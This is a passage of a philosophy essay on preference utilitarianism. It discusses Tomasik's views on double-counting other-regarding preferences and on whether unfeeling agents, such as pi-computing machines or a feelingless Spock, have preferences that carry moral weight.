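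Any theory that adds up preferences about other people may count the same good more than once. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and each has a preference of strength 100 to live. One has no friends. The other has 30 distant admirers who will never hear what happened, each with a preference of strength 5 that he live. The total is 100 for saving the first patient and 250 for saving the second. It seems unfair to let the admirers decide who gets the drug when the result won't affect them.

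Tomasik notices that if everyone cared about everyone else, and all of them got what they wanted, each person would benefit mainly from what happened to others. Suppose each person in a town of 1,001 cares about every other resident's good fortune a tenth as much as about her own. If everyone receives a benefit worth 1, she gains 1 from her own and 100 from the others', so 99 per cent of her gain comes from things that happen to other people. Tomasik suggests that this seems weird only because real people direct a large share of their concern at themselves. That self-concern makes the effect smaller, but it doesn't show that we should count gains that come from what happens to others.

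We could leave preferences about other people out of the total. That would be fair to the patient without friends, but it would also exclude the grandfather's wish, since it was about his grandson. The friend's wish about her diary would still count.

### Preferences without feeling

If a being can have preferences about things it will never experience, perhaps it can have preferences without experiencing anything. Tomasik imagines aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. If they are conscious, he thinks a preference utilitarian should give their goal some weight, however pointless it seems to us. He is also inclined to care about aliens that pursue goals without being conscious, although he doubts that an intelligent agent could be entirely without experience. He gives simple systems almost no weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than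 leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

A friend told Tomasik that she saw no reason to value an unfeeling thing differently from a rock. He replied that what an agent wants is valuable to that agent, even if it isn't valuable to her. But she could answer that nothing is valuable to something that can't feel.

Tomasik also argued that our experiences matter only because we care about them. People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant, and he does not think their pain is very bad. Sumner mentions lobotomy patients who said they still felt pain but no longer minded it. These cases suggest that pain is bad because people mind it. But minding may itself be a feeling, so the cases don't show that a being with no feelings can mind anything.

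People may mean four different things when they talk about what someone wants or what matters to her. The examples are about the mother who leaves money in her will to pay for a nurse for her son.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic state | Feeling good or bad | She feels wretched when she thinks of him alone |
| Felt desire | An urge or longing that draws her attention | She keeps thinking about finding him a nurse |
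| Belief-like preference | A judgement that one thing is better than another | She thinks it better to pay for a nurse than to go on a cruise |
| Choice-based preference | What she chooses, or would choose | She signs the will |

The mother has all four, but a person can have some without the others. An addict may long for a drug, judge that it would be better to stop, and get little pleasure from taking it.

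Tomasik and his friend can agree about beings with hedonic states or felt desires. They are more likely to disagree about a being like Mr Spock from Star Trek, if we suppose that he never feels pleasure, pain or longing. He may still consciously judge that it would be better for a distant colony to survive. If "feeling" means pleasure and pain, the friend has to say that his judgement gives us no reason to help the colony. If it means any conscious experience, she can agree with Tomasik that Spock's judgement matters.

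An unconscious machine that computes digits of pi is a harder case. It may choose whatever leads to more digits, but choosing is not obviously the same as caring. Even someone who takes Spock's judgement seriously could say that nothing seems better or worse to the machine, so switching it off does not wrong it. Tomasik would have to defend giving its goal weight by saying that choices are enough, or that the machine makes judgements without being conscious of them.

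He appealed to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want to be treated. He would want another agent to do what he cares about most, not whatever would make him happiest, so he thinks he should do the same for others. He later admitted that this is slightly circular, because it already assumes that what people want is what counts. A hedonist could instead adopt a rule of improving other beings' feelings, which would give us no reason to leave the machine running. She could still accept that the machine prefers more digits to fewer, and that its preference is about the digits.
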